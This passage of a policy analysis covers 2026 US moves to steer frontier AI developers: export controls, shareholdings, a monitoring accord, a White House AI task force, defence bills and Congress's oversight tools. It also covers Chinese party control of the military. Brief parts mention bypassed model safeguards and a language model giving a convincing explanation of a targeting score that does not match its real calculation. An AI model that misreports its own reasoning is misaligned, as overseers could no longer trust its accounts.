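On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters to stop computer chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This one covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users, including American customers.

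Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their hacking capabilities. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

Lutnick's legal authority was also doubtful. He relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the Commerce Department had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill then before Congress would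 give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Under the steel case, the 2018 statute strengthens Lutnick's position only if it covers what he did. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged his authority in court.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide.

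Some people suspected the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. That remains unproven, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI agreed, then released the model to the public on 9 July. It had just seen a rival lose two products for more than two weeks, so its agreement is weak evidence of what a developer would accept without a threat. A president gains a good deal of power from a voluntary process if companies believe an official can use an old statute against those who refuse.

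### Shares in the companies

A shareholding would give the government a more lasting position inside a company than a review or a letter. The Trump administration had already acquired several shareholdings in other industries without a new statute. In August 2025, it turned grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into about a tenth of the company's shares. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two months earlier, it had made a golden share a condition of approving the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company. That share carries a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, and its terms name Trump as the person who can use it while he is president.

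These deals show how a president could acquire a stake in an AI developer without nationalising it. If the company wants something from him, such as a grant or approval of a merger, he can ask for shares in return. The terms matter more than the size of the stake. Ten per cent of the votes, pledged to support management, would give him little say over how engineers train a model, while a golden share with a veto over new releases would give him a licensing power that the June order disclaims.

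Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed another route to public ownership, a tax that AI companies would pay in stock. A company could issue new shares to pay it, which would reduce existing owners' stakes without using up its cash. Only Congress can impose a tax, so it would have to pass the plan and could decide who holds the shares and how they are voted. If the Treasury secretary voted them, the president would gain influence over the choice of directors. He would have much less influence if the shares were held by an independent trust whose members served fixed terms.

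Supporters of public ownership can argue that taxpayers should share in profits that depend partly on public research and may come at the expense of people's jobs. But under either route, a government that owns shares earns more when the company grows, which gives it a financial reason to be lenient. Separately, members of Congress used the 2027 defence bills to try to limit the Pentagon's own shareholdings.

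### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
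- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord covers more than the June order, including biological and chemical dangers, but gives the government less to do. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, so both strict and lenient audits could satisfy it. The companies will meet among themselves to develop standards.

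Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The accord appears to have no legal force of its own, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could sue a company that broke it if the company had deceived its customers. For example, the commission could treat it as deceptive if a developer falsely advertised that outside auditors had checked its model. The commission's leaders would decide whether to act, and one of them soon took a second job at the president's request.

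### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on his social media platform on 4 October. It coordinates the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and its dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. He named four leaders, all of whom already ran an agency or a large office.

| Leader | Other post | What that post offers the Force |
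|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Oversight of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models are "covered" |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Power to demand documents, sue over deceptive practices and challenge mergers |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of war for research and engineering | Influence over what the Pentagon buys and funds |
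| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Hiring of technical staff across the government |

Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. An intelligence chief can warn companies about foreign theft and compare their models with secret information about Chinese ones, but is an odd choice to represent the government to churches and consumer groups, because most of the job is classified and concerns foreign threats.

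Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum behind the company's exclusion. When the company discusses safety with the Force, it may be talking to an official whose decision it is challenging in court. Kupor's office has no direct power to regulate developers, but it could bring in engineers who can check their claims. Kupor spent years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

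The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. This helps a president prevent departments from sending a company conflicting requests, which could easily happen when the June order alone involved the Treasury, the Department of War, Homeland Security and Commerce. The reporting line also bypasses the cabinet secretaries. Michael ordinarily answers to Hegseth, but in his work for the Force he can take a disagreement to the White House.

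El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement did not describe the Force's authority or oversight duties, or give it a role in enforcing the accord. Its charter calls for recommendations on responding to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. A president can create a committee of his own officials, but only Congress can give it new power over private companies. The Force can therefore bind a developer only if its members use the powers of their other posts or persuade another department to act.

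Congress did not create the Force, so it has to borrow staff and money from agencies that Congress already funds. An appropriations statute bars an agency that has existed for more than a year from paying its expenses unless Congress has specifically funded or authorised it. If the Force counts as an agency under that statute, it will need that funding or authorisation by October 2027.

The Force also has no legal duty to report to Congress, because no statute created it. Its leaders hold Senate-confirmed posts, and committees can question them about those posts. Clayton must help keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, a phrase Congress also used for atomic energy in 1946, but a meeting with an AI company about when to release a model is probably not an intelligence activity. Wiles needed no Senate confirmation, and presidents of both parties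 have resisted letting their closest aides testify.

Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. He also intends to consider what Congress could do, and cited how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. Unlike the Force, those regulators have statutory powers to punish a bank that ignores them.

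In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which the attorney general had set up in a memorandum of 13 October. The task force is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Notifying the task force can stop two offices from pursuing the same company in contradictory ways. It also gives political appointees an early chance to intervene, and the published descriptions do not cover whether those appointees may discuss a pending case with the Super Intelligence Force.

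### The trade commission's double role

On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Four days later, the FTC's chairman joined a body that deals with those developers on the president's behalf.

Ferguson's two jobs could conflict in two ways. If the Force wants a company to delay a model, and the company knows that Ferguson's staff are deciding whether to sue it, the company may agree in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit, even if nobody mentions the investigation. Or if his staff find that a leading company deceived its customers, Ferguson may hesitate to sue because a lawsuit would slow a business that the Force is supposed to keep ahead of China. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Ferguson's knowledge of consumer protection could also improve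 the Force's advice. He could reduce the conflict by leaving decisions about these companies to other commissioners.

Congress designed the commission in 1914 to be somewhat independent of the president. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three of the five may belong to one party, and the statute lets the president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that limit after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner over policy.

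Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let her dismissal take effect while it considered her case. The government asked the justices to overrule the 1935 decision. While the case was pending, at least, the president could remove a commissioner despite the statute. Supporters of the dismissals think voters should be able to hold an elected president responsible for everyone who enforces federal law. Opponents argue that a commissioner who can lose her job over one case will hesitate to investigate the president's friends or to spare his critics.

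Protection from removal would not make Ferguson independent. The president chooses the chairman from among the commissioners and can choose another without dismissing anyone. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important regulations to the White House and to follow his and the attorney general's reading of the law. Ferguson publicly defended the president's power to remove his fellow commissioners.

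### Do the companies control the White House instead?

Much of this evidence also fits the opposite account, that the companies use their access to influence the president. One telephone call stopped a mild order, and the version the president signed twelve days later cut the maximum review period by two-thirds. The order directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. Under the accord, the companies develop the standards they will meet. Sacks still advises the president, as does Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips the developers buy.

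Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* offers a version of this account in which both sides gain. The White House controls early access to powerful models, while the leading developers help run the system and gain official approval as responsible companies. Smaller competitors have to seek officials' favour under unpublished criteria. On this view, the largest companies may prefer a president's discretion to a statute, as long as they expect him to listen to them.

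The companies do not all want the same thing, though. According to Just Security, OpenAI planned to press for compulsory evaluations, and some industry leaders asked Washington for regulation in the weeks before the accord. Trump refused. Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's other supporters had urged him in May to require testing, also without success. Anthropic had to disable two of its best models in June, which would not have happened if the industry simply controlled policy.

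The companies have been most successful at keeping general rules weak, while the president has kept his freedom to act against any one of them. The weak rules help preserve that freedom, because a developer with no general rule to follow has none to cite when an official makes an unusual demand. This may suit a company while it is in favour, but one that falls out of favour has to sue under whatever older law the official used, and may lose weeks of sales before a judge hears the case. Congress loses power in either case, because the important decisions are made in private agreements it never votes on.

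November's elections may change what the companies want from the White House. In *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, Engadget predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate how AI companies dealt with the administration. Committees could subpoena a company's records of the August meeting or its correspondence with the Force. But most of the leading developers are federal contractors, so under Trump's order of 20 November they would probably have to tell the White House about such requests.

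## Congress and the 2027 defence bills: money, rules and oversight

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, and President Trump will have two more years in office. By mid-November they had won at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, counting allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The outgoing Congress still has to finish two defence bills for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Some members want those bills to set rules on how the Pentagon uses AI. The administration asked for money in a separate budget package to own the computers that run that AI.

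### The tools

Congress normally passes two defence laws a year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy. It can create a command, forbid a use of a weapon or require a report, but it does not release money. The appropriations act releases the money, and Congress can attach conditions, such as a ban on spending it on a particular kind of surveillance.

Committees can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate confirms senior civilians and officers. These tools differ in how many people must agree before Congress can use them.

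| Tool | What Congress could do about military AI | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization act | Forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons | Both chambers, usually including 60 senators, and the president |
| Annual appropriation | Pay for a data centre, with conditions | The same; either chamber can refuse the money |
| Budget reconciliation | Pay for a data centre, with few conditions | A simple majority in each chamber, and the president |
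| Hearing or subpoena | Question an official about a change to a model | One committee, or sometimes only its chair |
| Confirmation | Reject the head of a new command | A majority of the Senate |

The new Democratic majorities will therefore find it easier to block funding than to pass rules. With 55 senators, they would need Republican help to end debate on most bills, and they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Their best opportunity to pass rules is the authorization act, because it also covers popular provisions such as military pay, and a president may accept a limit he dislikes to get the rest. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count it in *The NDAA* among the few bills Congress has to pass every year.

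### The $46 billion request

The administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon in 2027, including $350 billion through reconciliation. According to MeriTalk, the reconciliation portion included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is 230 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic. Even if the government owned the computers, a private developer might still hold the weights of the models that run on them.

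Reconciliation is a fast procedure for laws on spending, taxes and the debt limit. The Senate can pass such a law by a simple majority, so the Republicans could have approved the $46 billion without the Democratic votes that an ordinary appropriation would have needed. Reconciliation goes through the budget and armed services committees, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains, and bypasses the appropriations committees, which examine the Pentagon's programmes line by line each year.

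Reconciliation also makes it harder to attach rules. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no real effect on the budget, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Congress could use a reconciliation bill to buy a data centre and perhaps set conditions on the purchase, but an objection would probably remove a general ban on using the data centre to profile Americans.

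Congress approved about $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in 2025, and the Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit it. Congress has regular leverage over a president who relies on soldiers, because their pay must be constantly renewed. A finished data centre still needs electricity, staff and eventually new chips, but these cost much less than building it. Congress therefore has the most leverage to set terms for a state-owned AI system before it pays for the computers.

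The Pentagon argued that reconciliation gives it flexibility for large, one-time investments. This argument is stronger for data centres than for missiles, which the services have to keep buying. But the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee called the overall strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress depends on predictable annual increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone". Appropriators of both parties have an interest in keeping spending decisions in their own committees, so their objections don't prove that they wanted to restrain military AI.

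In July the House approved a plan for a reconciliation bill with only $60 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Hegseth kept asking for at least $350 billion, whatever the election result. In November Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their annual bill. The annual bill includes $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for missile defence. If both sums came out of the $69 billion, about $19 billion would be left, too little to cover the AI request in full.

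By December reconciliation seemed to have reached a "dead end", according to a headline published alongside Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Trump nevertheless insisted that Congress could not cut his defence total. From January, Democrats could defeat a reconciliation bill in either chamber, so the $46 billion looks unlikely to pass in the form the administration wanted.

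The Pentagon can also get computing power by renting it with money from its ordinary budget or by letting companies build data centres on its land. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants a plan for private data centres on military bases. The military would guard the site, a company would own the machines, and their contract would determine who could switch them off.

### What the two authorization bills contain

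The Senate committee approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Its AI section largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. It also borrows from a bill by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, which would keep humans responsible for lethal force. The main provisions on AI and shareholdings are:

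- **Autonomous weapons, Senate text.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The department must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon's operational testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions. These details come from Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).
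- **Autonomous weapons, House text.** The committee's version gives the department a year to update its policy, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy must include a way to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.
- **Nuclear command.** The Senate text bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".
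- **Domestic surveillance.** The Senate text includes protections, but they are less specific than those in several other Democratic senators' bills.
- **Shareholdings.** U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has sections on the authority of the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon investment office, to buy shares, on reviewing ownership, and on notifying others of debt and equity investments.
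- **Failures.** Both bills create a central system for recording AI incidents in the department.

The Senate committee's text would change who can alter the rules on autonomous weapons. Hegseth can now rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote, but he could not repeal a statute. The committee is not trying to stop these weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text does not mention the directive's waiver process, so the department could argue that officials may still skip a review when they see an urgent military need.

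The testing rule also depends on funding. The administration proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds in the same year that the Senate bill would give the office this extra work. If Congress passed the rule and accepted the cut, the department would have few people to apply a strict legal standard.

The nuclear ban would put into law a limit similar to the one Trump rescinded along with Biden's AI framework. It would cover the decision to launch but not the choice of targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to cover in a separate bill. An AI system could still warn of an attack and recommend which sites to strike, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The ban would not affect the president's sole authority to order a launch.

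Even the Senate bill would not make Anthropic's two restrictions law. It allows lethal autonomous weapons if people can supervise them. On domestic surveillance, it does less than the other Democratic proposals to settle when officials may combine lawfully obtained records.

The provisions on shareholdings could increase the Pentagon's power as well as limit it. Clear authority to buy shares would remove some legal doubt about deals the administration already makes. A duty to notify Congress would help a committee learn early that the Pentagon was buying into an AI developer, but would not by itself allow the committee to stop the purchase.

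### Where the bills stood in December

None of these provisions had become law by early December, and the two chambers had not agreed on a text. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily reports it as 216 to 212. On 14 July, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's bill, mainly because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed.

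Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expected Congress to settle the authorization and spending bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Lawmakers had until 11 December to prevent a government shutdown. They could do so with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's spending and usually blocks new programmes. The Pentagon ran on one for a whole year for the first time in fiscal 2025.

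Another year of deadlock would delay large purchases of AI infrastructure, but it would not put the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could keep using the AI it already had, under rules written by Hegseth. Members who want to restrain military AI therefore can't rely on deadlock.

If the outgoing Congress does not pass the authorization bill, the bill dies on 3 January and the new Congress has to start again. Reed, whose text the Senate committee largely adopted, is in line to chair that committee, and Adam Smith of Washington is in line to chair its House counterpart. Democrats have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts and investments closely. The Autonomous Warfare Command's support in the authorization bill looked weak in December. Democrats will also control the Senate when Trump nominates the command's four-star commander, who needs the Senate's consent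 even if Hegseth delegates his own authority to the command.

### Did the Pentagon obey the 2026 act?

Congress passed the authorization act for fiscal 2026 in December 2025. It contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, and several of their deadlines have passed. Section 1535 required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April to prepare for advanced AI, including systems as generally capable as people. Section 1533 required it to set up a team by 1 June to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models.

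By 30 June no public document showed whether the steering committee existed or had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues. This is weak evidence of disobedience, because the act did not require the department to announce either step. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. The committee's report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, will be a clearer test of compliance, though a late or thin report would prove little about the cause.

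The act also leaves some gaps in oversight. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its "major" AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Software that advises 40 officers on whom to kill may therefore avoid the assessment required for a widely used email-writing tool.

Section 1061 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives a requirement of Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must explain the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. But if Hegseth's overdue revision of the directive removes a review, the department could skip that review without a waiver and would not have to give notice under Section 1061. An earlier law covers part of this gap by requiring a briefing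 within 30 days of any change to the directive.

Writers who advise clients on defence and talk to congressional staff make a broader accusation in an article on the national security site War on the Rocks. They say the administration responded to laws arising from the 2026 act by denying that Congress could limit its power, or by refusing outright to follow them. Refusal is the more serious charge, because presidents of both parties have signed defence acts while claiming that some provisions intrude on their constitutional powers, and then complied with many of them. But the accusation concerns defence policy generally and does not establish that the Pentagon broke an AI provision.

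The paper also claims that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive, which is slightly too strong. The head of the Government Accountability Office can sue over money that a president unlawfully withholds, and committees have sometimes gone to court over subpoenas. But these cases can take years, and if Congress holds an official in criminal contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

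Congress can get faster results by restricting money. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) notes that the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One section would limit the air force secretary's travel money until Congress gets a briefing about a laboratory project, and two others would limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Congress could do the same for AI by withholding part of the money for a data centre until it receives the steering committee's report.

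A determined president could ignore this too, by spending money that Congress had withheld. The House could then impeach him or the official responsible, but conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present, which the Democrats cannot reach alone. Without a conviction, Congress would depend on the Pentagon's accountants and lawyers to refuse to approve the spending, because they risk punishment if they approve an illegal payment.

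### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who worked as a national security lawyer in the Biden White House, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI can make secret national security work even harder to oversee. Engineers call an AI system a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot explain how it gets from one to the other. National security work is also a black box, because secrecy hides it from the public, most of Congress and most courts. When an agency uses such an AI system in secret, overseers may not know that it exists, and the officials who do know may not understand its decisions.

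Suppose a drone destroys a lorry abroad and kills nine people. The Pentagon calls them arms smugglers, but a newspaper reports that they were farm workers. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to know why the military chose that lorry.

Congress first has to learn that AI was involved. If a classified program recommended the lorry and an officer approved the strike, Directive 3000.09 may not apply, because the program gave advice and did not control a weapon. With only 40 users, the program also doesn't count as a "major" system under the 2026 act. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can legally confine the details to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. The two senators among them may learn about the program but be unable to discuss it with the staff who could help them understand it.

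Suppose they persuade the department to give a full briefing. Officers produce a log showing that the program gave the lorry a score of 0.91 out of 1, based on drone video, the lorry's route and a mobile phone on board. The log does not show how the program combined these clues. If the program is a language model, the committee could ask it to explain the score, but it might give a convincing explanation that did not match the actual calculation.

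A better method is to rerun the same model, removing one clue at a time. The score falls to 0.38 without the phone data, while removing the video barely changes it. Investigators now know that the phone data affected the score most, and they find that a smuggler had sold the phone to one of the farm workers a week earlier. The committee can ask why nobody checked who was carrying the phone, and whether the officer who approved the strike knew how much the score depended on the phone data.

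This test is possible only if the department has kept the original data and the exact version of the model. If engineers have updated the model and deleted the old copy, the new one might score the lorry differently for unrelated reasons. The Senate bill's rule on target-selection records would help if "logic" includes the model itself and the committee can get the records. Even a perfect test would not show whether the strike was lawful, because that also depends on what the officer knew and could reasonably have checked.

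As one remedy, Deeks proposed in a 2023 Lawfare article that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, though in extraordinary circumstances he can at first report only to eight congressional leaders. The finding cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a statute. A similar law for AI could require senior approval and a report to Congress before the Pentagon used a system to select human targets.

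In the example, the committee would have known about the program before the strike and could have asked how it treated phone data. But the committees cannot veto a covert action they are told about, and members cannot describe it publicly. Because a single system could make thousands of recommendations a day, a president might also approve a whole category of AI uses in one document. The law would have to require a new report when engineers changed the model or officers used it for a new purpose.

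In earlier work, Deeks argued that technology companies, allied states and local governments, all outside the usual branches of government, sometimes know enough about secret activities to object to them. An ally that supplied the phone data, for instance, could refuse to share more until the Pentagon explained the strike. A developer could do something similar if it could see how the military used its model, but Anthropic could not. These outsiders have their own interests, and full state ownership would remove the developer as an outside check.

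She has also argued that judges should press for AI systems that people can explain. Congress could do this by paying only for targeting software that lets investigators repeat a decision. The Pentagon may object that a more explainable model is sometimes less accurate, and that a mistake in either direction can kill people. That concern is reasonable, but keeping the data and an old copy of the model does not make the model less accurate.

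Congress would also need staff who could run such tests. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has proposed a joint House and Senate panel on AI, while John Hickenlooper of Colorado prefers a Senate select committee. Some Democrats about to lead existing committees worry that another panel would complicate their work. A joint panel could hire engineers with security clearances, as the postwar Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hired its own experts. But those engineers could investigate the lorry strike only if the Pentagon had kept the model that chose it.

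## China: AI under a ruling party that commands the army

Xi Jinping leads China's ruling Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and neither the courts nor the legislature can overrule him. In the United States, by contrast, disputes over military AI usually reach a court, a congressional committee or an election. If Xi's government took full control of a frontier AI system, no judge could forbid a use of it, and no opposition could win a majority and cut off its funding. Only his own officers, officials and engineers could still obstruct him.

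### How the party commands the army

Soldiers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) swear to obey the leadership of the Communist Party, whereas American officers swear to support the Constitution. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA. The party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the two work as a single institution, according to Zee News' *Xi purges Chinas top generals, including Galwan commander*. The commission usually has about seven members, most of them generals.

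Most large units have two leaders. The commander directs operations, while a political commissar, an officer who represents the party, handles personnel, discipline and political education. They make important decisions together in the unit's party committee. A commander who wanted to turn his troops against the leadership would therefore have to win over his commissar or bypass him. The commissar provides a permanent form of what Feaver calls police patrol monitoring.

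The five theatre commands, each of which directs all forces in its region, also pair a commander with a commissar. After a party meeting in October 2026, observers identified several new theatre chiefs from their uniform insignia and where they sat (The Star, *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks*, 2026). The government had not announced their appointments. The US Senate must confirm officers for comparable American posts, and it questions them in public first.

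### The purges

In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman and one of the few Chinese generals with combat experience, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. The legislature's standing committee removed both from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two of the original seven members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

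*Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the party's account. The commission's disciplinary body investigated the two men and accused them of disloyalty, forming "self-serving cliques" and taking bribes in return for promotions. On 21 September the Politburo, the party's leading group of about two dozen officials, approved the commission's reports, and the criminal cases were to go to military prosecutors. The charges may be true, but Xi heads both the Politburo and the commission, and nobody independent of him will examine them.

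At the start of 2023, at least 30 generals and admirals ran specialised departments and theatre commands. By February 2026, only seven still appeared to be active, according to a count in The New York Times' *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026). The party has also expelled the Eastern Theatre Command's former commissar and two former theatre commanders, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*.

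General Zhang Shengmin, the commission's only remaining member besides Xi, made his career in political and disciplinary work and oversaw the purges. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported that in October the party promoted him to the Politburo, which had no other military member. Only 162 of the 205 full members of the party's Central Committee attended the meeting that promoted him. The meeting also confirmed punishments for 34 full or alternate members, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*.

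The purges show that Xi can remove almost any officer. They also suggest that he has trouble judging officers before he promotes them, since he had chosen most of these men himself. Replacing them has been slow. *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (Mishra, 2026) quotes James Char, a Singapore-based specialist, as saying that Xi was filling the empty posts with second-line officers, mostly on an interim basis. Many senior posts still had acting or unconfirmed holders in August, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

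### Would AI help Xi watch his commanders?

No public evidence shows that Xi uses a frontier AI system to monitor his generals, so any account of how he might use one is inference. AI would probably be most useful to him against corruption. Suppose 14 colonels win promotion over better-qualified rivals, and each has lent money to the same general's brother-in-law. Inspectors who read one file at a time may never notice, but a system that reads every promotion file and bank record together could find the pattern in an afternoon. It could also compare a commander's reports on readiness with his unit's fuel use and repair records. Xi now depends on commissars and inspectors for such information, and they have friends and careers to protect. Better information would also ease the guardianship dilemma.

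Predicting disloyalty is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, and that lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. They are writing about control of the population, but the same trade-off applies to an officer corps. Suppose 10 of 200 senior officers are disloyal. A system that catches nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the loyal officers will produce 28 names, 19 of them innocent. If Xi dismisses all 28, he loses 19 loyal commanders and frightens the remaining officers. If he raises the threshold until only four loyal officers are flagged, the system may miss half of the disloyal ones.

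The system would also need to learn from past cases, and the available ones are officers Xi has already purged, some for corruption and some perhaps for unstated reasons. A model trained on them would learn to recognise officers like those Xi has removed, who may not resemble the officers who would plot against him.

Zhang Shengmin's rise shows how valuable the job of running an AI monitoring system could be. He may now help choose and vet the army's new commanders, according to a Japan Times assessment summarised in UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*. If his inspectors also ran the system, they could lower a friend's risk score or leave out their own records. Xi could not check millions of records himself, but he could give a second agency the same data and compare the results. The two agencies might then compete to accuse more officers.

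The engineers would have a similar advantage, since few other people could tell whether they had changed the model. But technical knowledge or closeness to Xi does not protect anyone from removal. According to Zee News, 12 people lost their seats in the legislature in August, including a former head of the commission's General Office and a former commander of the Strategic Support Force, which ran military space and cyber operations until 2024. Xi can dismiss the people who run his systems, although he loses some of their expertise each time.

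Xi might also want AI to help plan operations. For years the Chinese military press has complained of "five incapables", meaning that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. After the purges, a system that drafts plans may look even more attractive. But China has not fought a war for decades, so much of its data would come from exercises, and officers have an interest in making those look successful. According to analysts cited by UA.News, Zhang Shengmin's promotion suggests that political reliability now counts for more than combat experience. Officers promoted on that basis may be less able to spot a bad plan and less willing to tell Xi about it.

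China's official position is that military AI should be human-centred, safe, reliable and controllable. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Chinese scholars of military AI expect the danger to grow in stages, beginning with autonomous weapons and a lower threshold for conflict, then threatening strategic stability between great powers, and in the long run involving superintelligence. They propose stronger state governance and international rules, which might restrain a careless commander but offer little protection if the leader himself misuses the system. As in Trump's memorandum, the word "controllable" doesn't specify who has control, although an army that must obey the party would expect it to be the party's leader.

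### How the state steers private AI developers

Private companies build many of China's leading AI models. The Cairo Review calls the government's approach to them "state steering" and argues that Beijing rarely needs to seize a company, because it has so many other ways to influence one:

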